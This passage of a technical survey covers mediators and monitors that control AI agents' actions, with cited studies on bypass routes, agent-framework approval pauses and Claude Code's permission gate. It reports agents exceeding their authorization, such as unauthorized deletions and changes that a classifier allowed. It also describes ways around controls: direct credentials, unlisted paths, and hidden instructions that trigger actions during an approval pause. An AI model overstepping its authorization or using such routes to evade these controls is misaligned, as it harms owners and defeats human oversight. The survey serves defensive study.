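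*Who Holds the Pen?* reports that all 11 bypasses lay on surfaces excluded from its no-bypass claim. A bypass was grounds for exclusion, so this had to be true and is not separate evidence that the remaining surfaces are secure. Fresh tests of those surfaces would be, preferably run by people who did not build the system. The claim also does not cover undeclared external channels. Still, a limited claim with written conditions is more useful to an owner than a claim of full coverage that may have to be withdrawn.

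### What each method can show

| Method | What a clean result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | No execution of the modelled system breaks the property | Faults in the hardware, the set-up or anything else the proof assumes |
| Static analysis | The tool found no path in the code to a listed operation without a check | Operations that nobody listed, and code that the tool misinterprets |
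| Path enumeration | Every path on the list leads through the mediator | Paths that are not on the list, and decisions that have no effect |
| Testing | None of the attempts succeeded | Whatever nobody tried |

Clean test results can be used to estimate an upper limit on how often similar tests would reveal a bypass. Suppose each test independently has the same probability *p* of revealing one. The probability that 880 tests reveal none is (1 − *p*)⁸⁸⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.34%. So 880 clean results would make it unlikely that more than about one in 300 such tests would reveal a bypass. Like Fatmi's coverage figure, though, this limit is little help in estimating an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker does not choose attempts at random.

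Testing exercises the real hardware and configuration, which a proof has to assume. Any bypass it finds is certain to be real, whereas the 524 alarms in Linux led to one demonstrated exploit. It might be sensible to use static analysis to find suspicious places, then test those places, and keep proof for a component as small as seL4.

### Who lists the paths

All these methods depend on a list of what to check, but they get it from different sources. In seL4, the kernel's records supply the list of who can reach what, and the designer writes only the upper limit. In the Linux study, a compiler found the sensitive operations, but people had chosen the twelve kinds of data structure. Anima OS is supposed to refuse to load any program that requests a function outside its list of 18 sandbox functions. If it does, that list is complete, but Son decided which kinds of path to count. For SpecHarness,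 people drew the graph.

A list is more trustworthy if it comes from the mechanism that grants access. Within the assumptions of the seL4 proof, a program has no authority over an object unless the kernel's records contain that authority, whereas a hand-drawn graph may omit authority the program has. The withdrawn claim about Anima OS also shows that a list's length is a poor guide to its quality, because the earlier list was more than twice as long and contained no gaps.

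The firm could look for routes that bypass its mediator by comparing effects with decisions. Its bank statement lists every payment, and its mediator records every approval. A payment without a matching approval must have come by such a route or from a person. This check finds the route only after the money has gone, and it does not work for leaks, because the firm has no comparable record of what outsiders have learned.

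It could also set the mediator to refuse everything in a test copy of the system, then have agents and human testers try to make a payment. Any payment that still goes through reveals an unmediated path. Deng and colleagues did something similar by answering "Reject" at individual approval steps, but here the mediator would refuse actions across the whole system.

Another way is to have two teams list the routes independently. Suppose one team lists 20, the other lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20 routes, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the routes, there are 15 / 0.6 = 25 in total. Together the lists contain 23, so about two are missing. This estimate assumes every route is equally easy to find. A forgotten key to a cloud machine is hard for both teams to find, so the number of missing routes is probably higher.

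## Several mediators working together

A firm may find all its routes and still have no single point that lies on all of them. Its smallest cut is the payment service and the mail server, which run on different machines. If it guards the exits instead, it needs three mediators. Each mediator then decides on only part of what the agents do, but the owner's rules may cover their actions as a whole.

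### Central and local mediators

A firm can route all its agents' actions through one gateway, put a mediator beside each agent, or put a mediator at each resource. This choice determines which rules a mediator can apply without querying another mediator.

| Place | Actions it decides on | A rule it can apply alone | What stops if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central gateway | All actions of all agents | No mail after anyone reads the confidential file | Everything |
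| Beside each agent | All actions of one agent | The worker sends at most 20 mails a day | That agent |
| At each resource | All agents' actions on one resource | Payments total at most 2,000 euros a day | That resource |

A mediator at the payment service can easily add up the payments, because they all arrive there, but it has no record of who read the confidential file. The worker's own mediator records what the worker read but not what the planner spent.

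In *Law-Governed Interaction*, Minsky and Ungureanu (2000) worked out the design with a mediator, which they call a controller, beside each agent. Their agents can be programs or people. All controllers in a group apply the same set of rules, the "law", and each one keeps a small record about its own agent that the agent cannot change directly. When an agent sends a message, its controller decides what to do based only on the message and this record. It can only update the record or pass something on. The recipient's controller makes a second decision when the message arrives. Each message carries a hash of the law, and the receiving controller rejects the message if the hash doesn't match that of its own law.

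The main example is a budget for querying a shared database. Each query costs one unit, a regulator hands out the units, and clients can pass units to each other. If a client with 5 units gives 3 to another, the sender's controller subtracts 3 before forwarding the transfer, and the recipient's controller adds 3 when it arrives. No controller needs to know the group's total. A client that makes no query for ten seconds must return its units to the regulator. If a transfer cannot be delivered, the sender's controller restores the units. This seems safe only if that controller is sure the transfer did not arrive, because otherwise both clients could end up with the same units.

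Agents use their controllers voluntarily, so they have to obey the law only if the database refuses all queries that do not come through a controller. Complete mediation therefore still depends on the resource. Minsky and Ungureanu concentrate on accidental violations, such as those caused by bugs. To stop malicious ones, somebody must certify the controllers and the machines they run on, and the controllers must sign their messages. An AI agent that follows a stranger's instructions is closer to the malicious case, so its controller should not run where the agent could tamper with it.

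This affects the delay, which Minsky and Ungureanu estimated by assuming that a message between distant networks takes 100 milliseconds and a decision takes one or two.

| Arrangement | Extra delay, relative to an unmediated message |
|---|---|
| Controllers on the agents' own machines | 2% |
| Central coordinator | about 100% |
| Controllers on separate, trusted machines | about 200% |

Local controllers are by far the fastest when they run on the agents' own machines. On separate machines, they are slower than a central coordinator because each message makes three long trips instead of two, but they can still handle more traffic. At 2 milliseconds per message, a coordinator can process 500 messages a second for the whole group, while *n* controllers can process 500*n* if the traffic is evenly spread. But 500 messages a second would be enough for 2,500 agents that each act once every five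 seconds, so few firms would need local controllers for their capacity alone.

Minsky and Ungureanu also show that their controllers can enforce any policy a central coordinator can, because the law can direct every message to one agent that decides for the group. But doing so makes the system centralized again, so the design works best for rules that concern one agent at a time. Minsky (2014), in *Bracing Heterogeneous Distributed Systems via Built-in Frameworks*, later proposed building this kind of decentralized control into a whole system, including its messages to the outside world.

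### Two mediators and one budget

Suppose the planner and the worker share a budget of 100 euros. Each has its own mediator with a copy of the total spent so far, and both copies show zero. Each agent requests a payment of 60 euros at the same time. Each mediator finds that 60 euros is within the budget and approves the payment. By the time the mediators exchange updated totals, the firm has spent 120 euros, 20 more than the budget.

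Mediation was complete, but the two payments were concurrent, so neither decision could take the other into account. In the worst case, each mediator could admit the full budget of 100 euros, so *m* mediators could admit *m* times the budget.

A central ledger prevents this by putting the requests in order. It approves the first payment of 60 euros and refuses the second, which would bring the total to 120. But if the worker's mediator loses its connection to the ledger, it must hold every payment, even one of 5 euros, until the connection returns.

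The firm could also give each mediator its own budget of 50 euros. Both can then keep working without any connection, and together they cannot admit more than 100 euros in payments. But if the planner's first payment is for 60 euros, its mediator refuses it, even though the firm still has its full 100 euros. In the terms used for single monitors, this design is sound but not transparent. Adding mediators makes the problem worse. Ten would have 10 euros each, and none could admit a payment of 11.

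Transfers like those in law-governed interaction help as long as the connection works:

| Step | Planner's share | Worker's share | In transit | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| The worker's mediator gives up 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| The planner's mediator receives 10 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| The planner pays 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Each row adds up to 100. If the worker now asks to pay 60, its mediator correctly refuses. If the network loses the transfer, the firm cannot use those 10 euros until somebody resolves the failure, but it cannot overspend. The owner can also set the shares in advance, giving more to the agent that usually makes larger payments.

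Mediators can easily split a budget because it is a sum. The rule against sending mail after the confidential file is read has no amount to divide, but two mediators can still enforce a strict interpretation of it. Before releasing the file, the file store's mediator sends the mail server's mediator a request to stop all mail and waits for confirmation, so any mail is sent before the file is read. If the connection fails before the request arrives, the file stays closed and mail continues, so the owner has in effect given mail priority over reading the file.

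### Consistency and availability

No protocol can remove the conflict in the budget example. *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2002) proves more generally that a service that stores a value cannot guarantee both consistency and availability if the network can lose messages. In the paper, a service is consistent if its operations appear to happen one at a time, as they would on a single machine, and available if every request to a working machine eventually gets a response. Eric Brewer had conjectured the result two years earlier.

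Their proof divides the machines into two groups and assumes that the network loses every message between them:

1. A client writes a new value in the first group. The service is available, so the write finishes.
2. Another client then reads the value in the second group, which must also respond.
3. The second group has received nothing from the first, so it is in the same position as if nobody had written anything. It returns the old value.
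4. The read began after the write had finished, so a consistent service would have returned the new value.

The same reasoning applies to the budget. Suppose the connection is down and the worker asks to pay 60. Its mediator cannot tell whether the planner has spent 60 or nothing, so it must treat both cases alike. If it admits the payment, the agents may overspend. If it refuses the payment, it may be refusing one that is within budget, and if it waits, the worker gets no answer.

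| Design | Always answers | Never overspends | Never refuses a lawful payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies of the total | yes | no | yes |
| Central ledger | no | yes | yes |
| Split budget | yes | yes | no |

A mediator that fails closed when it loses contact still counts as available, as the split budget does, because Gilbert and Lynch's definition of availability requires only a response, and a refusal is a response.

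Clocks help somewhat. Without them, a machine cannot tell a lost message from a slow one. Gilbert and Lynch show that a service that always answers, even when messages are lost, then cannot guarantee consistency even in runs where every message arrives. If machines can measure time and messages have a known maximum delay, a machine can wait that long before concluding that a message is lost and using an old value. Gilbert and Lynch also describe a service that limits how long old values can persist after the network recovers. This is a reasonable compromise for a web cache but less useful for payments, because money spent on the basis of an old total is still gone when the network recovers.

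The firm can make outages rarer by keeping the ledger on several machines that decide by majority. With three machines, the ledger can survive the loss of one. If the network splits, only the side with two machines can continue, and a mediator that can reach only the third still has to wait.

### Monitors that exchange unfinished rules

A central observer of a distributed system normally receives every event from every component. *Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) replaces this observer with local monitors that check rules written in linear temporal logic. After each step, a monitor works out which part of a rule the latest event has settled, and the monitors send each other only the part that still has to be checked.

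Suppose one monitor observes payments, another observes the account, and the rule is "no payment while the account is frozen". If a payment goes out at step 5, the first monitor cannot determine whether the account was frozen. It rewrites the account condition as "the account was not frozen one step ago" and sends it to the second monitor, which receives it at step 6. The second monitor checks its record for step 5 and reports a violation if the account was frozen. If no payment goes out at step 5, the rule holds at that step whether or not the account is frozen, so the first monitor does not need to send a message.

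Bauer and Falcone prove that whenever a local monitor reports a violation, the global trace violates the rule, and that once the trace makes a violation certain, some monitor will report it, though possibly some steps late. The delay arises because a rule about several components may have to pass through several monitors, and each message takes a step. In their tests, the monitors sent considerably fewer messages than a central observer would have needed.

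The method assumes a synchronous network, in which every message sent in one step is available in the next. Networks in cars and aircraft can work this way, but agents communicating over the internet have no such guarantee. Even a one-step delay is too long for a mediator if the payment goes through in the meantime.

Gallay and Falcone (2021), in *Decentralized LTL Enforcement*, remove this problem by making the system wait to produce its next event until the local enforcers have dealt with the current one. Each enforcer can read and change only the facts about its own component, such as whether a payment is taking place. Together, the enforcers must be sound and transparent. The paper also defines an optimal correction as one that changes as few facts as possible.

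The enforcers can use either of two algorithms. In the first, they consider every combination of facts. They pass the rule from one to the next, and each fills in what it observes and discards combinations that cannot lead to an acceptable result. This finds an optimal correction, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact. In the second, each enforcer settles its own facts before passing the rule on. This takes less computation and communication, but the correction may not be optimal.

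Suppose every payment must have an approval and an entry in the books, and separate enforcers control the payment, the approval and the entry. The worker attempts a payment with neither an approval nor an entry. The optimal correction removes the payment, which changes one fact. Under the second algorithm, the payment's enforcer might decide first and keep the payment, because the other two enforcers could still make it acceptable. They would then have to add both the approval and the entry.

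The model in Gallay and Falcone lets enforcers change any fact about their own component, so an enforcer could correct a payment that lacks only an approval by forging the approval. This could even count as an optimal correction, because adding the approval and removing the payment each change one fact. Before using the model for agents, the firm would have to specify which facts only a person may change. The method also assumes that messages arrive reliably and that all enforcers are honest, so it does not cover a broken connection or a compromised mediator.

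*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) avoids the extra messages by attaching the necessary facts to messages that the agents send anyway, so each mediator can decide immediately. However, its rules concern only what happened causally before an action, so they could not prevent two concurrent payments of 60 euros.

### Centralizing only the final commit

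The agents themselves do not have to wait for a central service while they work. Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, an unreviewed preprint by a single researcher, proposes that agents work in parallel from whatever information they have, while one central service controls every effect. The design adapts a database technique called optimistic concurrency control, in which transactions run without locking the data and start again if somebody has changed it. It works as follows:

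1. An agent submits a proposed action with a list of the policies, facts and software versions it depends on.
2. The service compares this list with the current versions. If a relevant one has changed, it rejects the proposal as stale, and the agent starts again with current information.
3. Otherwise, a verifier checks the proposal and its evidence.
4. If the proposal passes, the service records its approval, a unique identifier for the effect and a command to carry it out, all in one indivisible step.
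5. Another program sends the command. If the reply gets lost, a retry uses the same identifier, so that the effect does not happen twice.

In the budget example, each agent could prepare a payment of 60 euros while the total spent was zero. The service would admit one and reject the other as stale, and the second agent would find on its next attempt that only 40 euros were left. If the service is unreachable, the agents can keep computing, but none of their proposals take effect.

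Salas tested parts of this design in three studies. In the first, a prototype managed the approval of new suppliers. Salas ran each of two workflows three times with the language model Phi-4. When the tax rules changed partway through, the prototype repeated only the tax check and kept the results of the other checks.

In the second study, Salas ran the central service and a simulated outside system on one computer, using proposals that a language model had produced earlier. Two of the three arms included eight added actions that bypassed the service with direct credentials. In one of those two arms, a program compared the service's records with the outside system's journal.

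| Arm | Commands from the service | Effects outside | Bypasses | Bypasses detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direct credentials, with comparison | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct credentials, no comparison | 18 | 26 | 8 | 0 |
| Direct credentials, with comparison | 18 | 26 | 8 | 8 |

The service's own records were consistent in every arm and did not show the eight additional effects. The comparison found all eight within 61 to 130 milliseconds, but only after they had happened. Like matching a bank statement against approvals, this check depends on a complete record, and the test's journal was complete by construction. The result also doesn't measure how often agents would find a bypass, because Salas put all eight there on purpose.

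The third study concerned systems that cannot send everything through a central service. Three local gateways admitted effects using stored copies of the policy, and a cluster of three machines coordinated them. Under normal conditions, the gateways made 60 commits, none stale, premature or duplicated, although they were on different versions of the policy for 174 milliseconds. Salas then tested two failures. When a clock was wrong by more than the design allowed, a gateway that relied on time alone committed an effect about 26 milliseconds too early. When the cluster lost its majority, no unsafe effect occurred, but recovery took 545 milliseconds, longer than the 500-millisecond limit Salas had set beforehand.

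Salas advises centralizing the final commit wherever complete mediation is available. Where it is not, Salas recommends letting local gateways control only the effects that have to continue without it, and using an independent journal to look for bypasses. The experiments do not test this advice directly, because they do not run both designs on the same work or cut the central service off from its agents. The advice rests mostly on the argument that a central commit does not need agreement between the clocks and stored policies of several gateways. The budget example also supports it, provided the firm can accept a pause when the service is down. For a firm that pays a few dozen invoices a day, a pause is probably much cheaper than an overspend.

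A central service can use more than one machine or ledger. Salas allows separate ledgers for different customers or jurisdictions, as long as each effect has one authoritative order of decisions. An action that concerns two ledgers needs a check against both. Salas has not measured how well this scales. The service also cannot detect a stale proposal if the proposal's list of dependencies is incomplete. For example, if the worker left the total spent off the list, the second payment of 60 would pass the comparison, and only the verifier could still stop it.

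### Replacing the mediator with a protocol

All these designs rely on trusted mediators. Game theorists and cryptographers have studied whether the participants could replace a mediator by exchanging messages among themselves. In their work, a mediator is a trusted party that collects private information from the participants and sends each of them a result computed from it. For example, it might collect votes and return the majority's choice.

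*Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) gives conditions under which participants can get the same outcome without a mediator as with one. "Cheap talk" means messages that commit nobody to anything, and "asynchronous" means that messages can take arbitrarily long but eventually arrive. Of the *n* participants, up to *k* may deviate together if they would gain by it, and up to *t* more may do anything.

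| Participants needed | Further conditions | Result | Minimum for *k* = *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* > 4*k* + 4*t* | none | exact | 9 |
| *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | none | small error | 7 |
| *n* > 3*k* + 4*t* | punishment, known preferences | exact | 8 |
| *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | stronger punishment, known preferences | small error | 6 |

A punishment here is a way for the other participants to act that leaves the deviators worse off than if they had cooperated. Participants leave instructions for it in advance, like a will, and an executor carries them out if the conversation never finishes because the participants are still waiting for a message. The conditions also require a private channel between every two participants and a limit on the number of messages in the original exchange with the mediator.

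If messages arrived in fixed rounds, seven participants would be enough to get the exact result without punishment, instead of nine. An asynchronous network needs more because a participant cannot tell whether another is deliberately silent or its message is delayed.

*Security in Asynchronous Interactive Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2019) considers *n* participants, of whom *t* are malicious, and does not model incentives. It shows that the honest participants can reproduce any bounded interaction with a mediator, without using one, if *n* > 4*t*, and that no protocol can do this exactly with fewer participants. If *n* > 3*t*, malicious participants can prevent honest ones from finishing, but any honest participant that finishes has a correct result. One malicious participant among four can therefore block a decision but not falsify it, and among five it can do neither.

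The firm's two agents are too few for any of these results to apply. Adding more may not help if they are copies of one model, because a malicious email that misleads one could mislead them all. In that case, *t* would be close to *n*.

A more basic obstacle is that this kind of mediator only gives advice. In the model Abraham and colleagues use, the participants exchange messages with the mediator and then make their own moves. The mediator can tell the worker not to pay an invoice, but if the worker has the payment password, it can pay anyway. Self-interested participants follow the advice because they gain nothing by ignoring it. An agent under a stranger's control has no such reason, and one improper payment may be all the stranger wants. A protocol among the agents therefore cannot provide complete mediation.

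Such a protocol could still be useful inside a mediator. The firm could have five machines jointly decide on each payment, with the payment service refusing any payment that lacks matching approvals from at least two of them. An attacker who controls one machine would then have to take over a second to get a payment falsely approved, because otherwise at least one of the two approvals would have to come from an honest machine.

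## Where mediators sit in AI agent systems and how much they cover

Each of the firm's mediators has to run somewhere between the language model and the bank account. Suppose the worker tries to pay a supplier 900 euros. The model writes a request, and the harness turns it into a tool call, which may pass through a tool gateway. A program then requests a network connection from the operating system, and the payment request leaves the firm's network and reaches the payment service. A mediator could stop the payment at any of these points, but it would have different information at each.

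| Place | What the mediator has | What it cannot tell | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Tool, amount, supplier and the conversation so far | What a program does once it is running | The harness's code and the tools' descriptions of themselves |
| Tool gateway | Tool, amount and supplier | Why the worker is paying, unless the harness passes on the user's request | That every tool call comes through the gateway |
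| Operating system | A process sent some bytes to the payment service's address | Whether the bytes are a payment, if they are encrypted | The kernel, and that the agent runs nowhere else |
| Network exit | A machine sent some bytes to that address | The same, and usually which program sent them | That the machine has no other connection |
| Payment service | Amount, supplier and credential | Why the worker is paying | The service, and whoever issues credentials |

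Mediators placed lower in the system, from the harness down to the network, cover more routes but have less information about each action. Every program on a machine, whichever tool started it, needs the operating system to open a file or a connection, so a mediator there covers routes that are separate in the harness. But by that point the program has broken its task down into a few general operations, which are the same for a payment and a balance enquiry. A mediator at the payment service also covers all routes to the firm's money, and it can read the amount and the supplier because the service needs them to make the payment.

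*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) sets out requirements for systems that check agents' actions before they take effect. It compares four places to put such a system: a tool gateway, the harness, the operating system's kernel, and the servers of a company that runs the agent for its customers. Its ratings, such as "high" or "low" resistance to bypass, are judgements about the designs.

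### Inside the harness

*Metis* (Yu, 2026) presents a harness for coding agents that passes each tool call through a single gate before running it. The gate covers built-in tools, plugins and tools on outside servers, which are all in one registry. It returns "allow", "ask" or "deny", depending on the tool, its input, the user's rules and the files involved.

Yu tested whether the gate's decision about a change depends on the route used to make it. The test covered one permitted and one forbidden change for each of five routes: a built-in file tool, the shell, an alternative name for a tool, an outside tool server and a plugin. The gate decided all ten cases correctly. But Yu checked only the decisions and never ran the changes, so the test does not show that a change would be held until the gate had decided.

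A sub-agent in Metis gets a copy of the gate and a shorter list of tools. In one test, these two protections blocked an unauthorized effect and hid all five tools the sub-agent was not supposed to have. Without them, the effect went ahead and all five tools were visible. Yu ran one case for each condition and removed both protections together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

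The main advantage of placing a mediator in the harness is access to context. Errico describes a user who asks for help preparing for a client meeting. The agent reads the client's account and emails, finds a remark about a competitor's prices, looks up the competitor, and ends up in confidential strategy documents. Each step seems reasonable given the one before. To detect how far the agent has strayed, a mediator needs the original request, which is readily available in the harness. Errico proposes scoring how similar each action is in meaning to that request. Because the score can be wrong, it could supplement fixed rules but not replace them.

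Coverage depends on how thoroughly developers connect the mediator to the tools. Errico points out that the mediator misses tools that developers add later without connecting them, and rates the harness's resistance to bypass as medium. The mediator also relies on each tool's declared properties. Metis does not claim protection against tools with deliberately false declarations of their side effects, and this limit would also apply if a developer overlooked a side effect.

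Trust in a mediator also depends on what happens when a check breaks down. Metis lets the user choose a mode that skips most permission questions. Some fixed checks still apply in this mode, but if the classifier that runs after them breaks down, the action goes ahead. AARM forbids any mode that bypasses the policy on failure, so Metis would probably not conform to it in this mode.

Some agents operate programs through the screen, with mouse and keyboard. Yu describes a separate gate for these actions. It identifies the foreground application and allows reading, clicking or typing according to that application's permission level. If it cannot identify the application, it refuses the input. It has no information about what a click does, so it treats confirming a payment and closing a window in the same application as the same action.

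### At a tool gateway

A tool gateway is a separate server between the harness and the tools. Adding one only requires changing the address the harness uses for its tools. The agent's code cannot change the gateway's rules. Because tool protocols such as the Model Context Protocol describe each tool's inputs, the gateway can check the supplier and the amount directly. If the gateway stops working, tool calls fail, so this design fails closed.

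The gateway's decisions cover only the calls that reach it. Errico lists shell commands, local files, raw database connections and direct web requests as outside its coverage. In the firm's graph, a mediator at the gateway left four of the six routes open. The gateway can keep a record of earlier tool calls and use it to block an email to an outside address after the agent has read confidential data, but only if that read also went through the gateway.

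The firm might also use an agent that runs on another company's servers, where the firm doesn't control the network, the code, or the machine. The vendor would then have to consult the firm's policy service before each tool call and wait for the answer. Errico's specification does not accept a notification that arrives while the action is running. Even if the vendor offers an interface for this, the firm has to trust the vendor to use it for every action. If the vendor offers no such interface, the firm can still put mediators at the services it runs itself.

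### In the operating system

On Linux, a monitor can use eBPF to attach small checking programs to the kernel. These programs run when a process opens a file, starts another program or makes a connection, whichever tool or programming language the agent used. Errico rates this placement highest for resistance to bypass, because a process would have to break the kernel or run on another machine to avoid the checks.

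Errico divides rules about actions into four groups:

- Some actions are always forbidden.
- Some are normally allowed, but refused when the context makes them suspicious.
- Some are normally refused, but allowed when the context shows that the user wants them.
- Some have to wait until more information is available.

A kernel monitor can enforce the first group well, for instance by blocking a file path or a network address. It cannot enforce the other three on its own, because the kernel has no record of what the user asked for. Vendors therefore cannot claim AARM conformance for a kernel monitor alone, and AARM recommends using one as a second layer behind a mediator with more context. Son's mediator for tool calls differs because it runs in a kernel but receives whole tool calls.

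### Encrypted traffic and the network exit

Programs usually encrypt a web request before they hand it to the operating system. A monitor in the kernel's network code, or at the edge of a firm's network, can therefore read the destination address, the number of bytes and the time, but not the content. It can allow or block requests to a payment service, but it cannot enforce a rule about who receives the money.

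The firm can check the content of each request in the harness, before encryption, or at the payment service, after decryption. It can also route the traffic through a proxy, a server that decrypts each request, checks it, and sends it on over a second encrypted connection. The proxy can read every password and customer record that passes through it, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

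A mediator at the network exit can be useful without reading the content of requests. If it blocks every connection except those to the tool gateway, network requests have to go through the gateway, which can read their content. *Kairos* applies a similar idea on one machine, with a monitor at the isolated agent's exits.

This arrangement depends on what the permitted destinations can do and whether the machines have other connections. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were also supposed to be isolated reached one another and Hugging Face.

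### Credentials that only a broker holds

A mediator at the resource works only if the resource rejects requests from everyone else. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes such a design for agents that manage cloud computers. The agents have no credentials for changing the production system, and only the broker can obtain them.

In the paper's example, an agent proposes to open one port of a firewall to a given range of addresses. A separate service examines the proposal and, if it approves, signs a certificate for that exact change. When the agent asks for the change, the broker checks:

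- that the signature is valid and the certificate has not expired
- that the request matches the certificate
- that the policy is still current and nobody has revoked the certificate
- that the firewall has not changed too much since the approval
- that nobody has used the certificate before.

If all checks pass, the broker obtains a temporary credential for this change, makes the change, and signs a record of the result.

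The cloud provider's permission system can limit a credential to one type of action on one firewall, but may not be able to limit it to one port. If it can't, the request has to pass through the broker's proxy, which checks the port against the certificate. If neither the provider nor the proxy can enforce some part of the certificate, the broker refuses the request without obtaining a credential.

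He and Yu tested 1,000 cases of each of nine kinds of fault, including forged certificates, reused certificates, mismatched requests and a lost connection to the revocation service. No unauthorized change took effect, but for all nine kinds of fault, a part of the broker rejected the request. The tests therefore provide little evidence about requests that never reach the broker. For those, the guarantee depends on the assumption that the cloud provider accepts changes only from the broker and the temporary credentials it issues.

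The broker also relies on saved answers, which Saltzer and Schroeder warned about. It fetches the latest state from the revocation service every five seconds. In tests, the broker was rejecting all affected requests within 5.2 seconds of a revocation. If it loses contact with the service, it rejects every request once its saved answer is five seconds old. The temporary credentials last at least 15 minutes on Amazon's cloud and can remain valid after the change they are for, so they too must have narrow permissions and be kept away from the agent.

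The design controls changes but not reading, because agents need read-only access to collect evidence for their proposals. For the firm, such a broker would protect the bank account much better than the customer list. The broker also cannot judge whether a certified change is sensible. The design leaves that to the service that issues the certificates.

### Fifteen paths and eight designs

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compares placements by working out which of 15 paths from an agent's decision to its effect a control in a given position would check. The paths include tools that run inside the harness, programs that the harness starts, direct network connections, local and remote tool servers, sub-agents, jobs that run later, and exchanges with a tool server that are not tool calls.

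| Design | Paths always checked | Paths blocked by the network | Paths that depend on the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The same gateway, with direct connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct connections blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Harness's permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Harness's permission checks and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 |
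| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 |

Adding a gateway to the harness's checks does not increase the number of paths covered, because the harness already checks the calls that the gateway would receive. The second check may still be useful if the first one makes mistakes. Five of the 15 paths bypass every design above the kernel, so no combination of gateways and harness checks would cover them. The kernel misses tools whose effects stay inside the harness's memory, but the harness can check those tools. Toyoda and colleagues classified existing products and found that most were in positions with narrow coverage, and that gateways were the largest group.

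These numbers come from analysis, and some would change with the harness. For example, the table counts file operations by a harness's built-in tools as unchecked in all the harness designs, but Metis puts its built-in file tool through the gate. The list of 15 paths may also be incomplete, like any list that somebody has to draw up. Toyoda and colleagues developed it in discussion with two AI models, which proposed and reviewed candidates, but this does not establish that they found every path.

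They also ran all eight designs on the same 15 actions, which covered only four of the 15 paths. A fixed script issued the actions, with no language model involved, so every design faced the same attempts. A sensor in the host's kernel recorded what happened, and a program compared the sensor's record with the control's. This caught actions that a control had missed and could also reveal refused actions that had happened anyway.

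Permission checks in the harness and a gateway covered all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which included file writes, new processes and network connections, took effect unchecked. The kernel control was ActPlane, an existing enforcement system. It checked seven actions, refusing one, and missed eight. The eight included all seven tool calls, although the table lists tool calls among the actions a kernel control can check. A control in the kernel can check a path only if someone has written a hook for it.

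The harness and the gateway checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the remaining eight actions. The last was a type of network message for which ActPlane had no hook, but in a separate run, a block on direct connections stopped both of the workload's direct network actions. A system with all three controls should therefore have checked or blocked all 15 actions. Nobody ran that combination, and doing so would not test the 11 paths that the actions did not use.

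In these tests, a "checked" action is one that passed a point where the control could decide whether to allow it. That decision may still have been wrong.

### Approval steps that hold back only one action

Developers often build harnesses from frameworks that include functions for asking a person's approval, cancelling a run or setting a time limit. An owner who uses these functions would expect that nothing needing approval happens while the run is paused for approval, that a rejected action never happens, that no action happens twice when the run resumes, and that nothing more happens after a cancellation or a timeout. *Stop Means Stop* tested six widely used frameworks with small programs that contained no language model, and none met all four expectations.

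The main failure occurs when an agent proposes several actions in the same step and only some need approval. Suppose the worker proposes a payment and an email to the supplier together, and the payment needs approval. The framework pauses the payment but sends the email while the owner is still deciding. If she then rejects the payment, the supplier already has an email saying the money is on its way. This happened in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The sixth framework, CrewAI, only offers a review after the action.

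As with the Vite installation, this breaks complete mediation only if the effect, here mail to suppliers, is protected. Otherwise the framework worked as coded, but the pause misled the owner. The paper calls this a contract mismatch and leaves it to the frameworks' developers to say whether each case is a bug.

The study ran real models 1,200 times on unmodified frameworks, and an action took effect during the pause in 215 runs (18%). Whenever a model placed such an action beside an approval step, the action went through. The failure rate depended heavily on the task and the model, reaching 44% in the worst case. In more natural customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, the models made their changes one at a time, and the failure did not appear. Hidden instructions could reliably trigger it, however, so a long period without trouble does not show that a firm's approval step works.

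The study's fix, SoundGate, is a separate program that every effect must pass through. It holds all of a run's effects during a pause, cancels rejected ones, recognises duplicates and refuses anything that arrives after a cancellation. It blocked every failure the study had measured on the six frameworks and released the approved effects. Like the paper's other claims about preventing effects, these results assume complete mediation.

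A harness can avoid the problem with simultaneous actions. When a model proposes several calls together, Metis settles every question about them before it starts any. At the firm, this would have held the mail until the owner answered about the payment. The protection doesn't extend to effects that a program causes after the gate has let it start.

### Claude Code's permission gate

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier based on a language model makes most of the approval decisions the user would otherwise make. The harness always allows read-only tools. It also allows file edits inside the project directory without consulting the classifier, on the grounds that developers can review them later and routine coding should not have to wait. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and the creation of sub-agents.

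Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this division in April 2026 with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were easy to overstep, and nobody was attacking the agent. One request was to cancel a user's old computing job for a certain ticket, on a system where other jobs had similar names. Other requests involved deleting code branches or stored files, or restarting services. For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the user had authorized the agent to change.

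The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Another model compared each one with the authorized items. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

| | Went to the classifier | File edits that skipped it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized and allowed | 64 | 51 | 115 |
| Unauthorized and blocked | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Authorized and allowed | 47 | 42 | 89 |
| Authorized and blocked | 22 | 0 | 22 |
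| **Total** | **160** | **93** | **253** |

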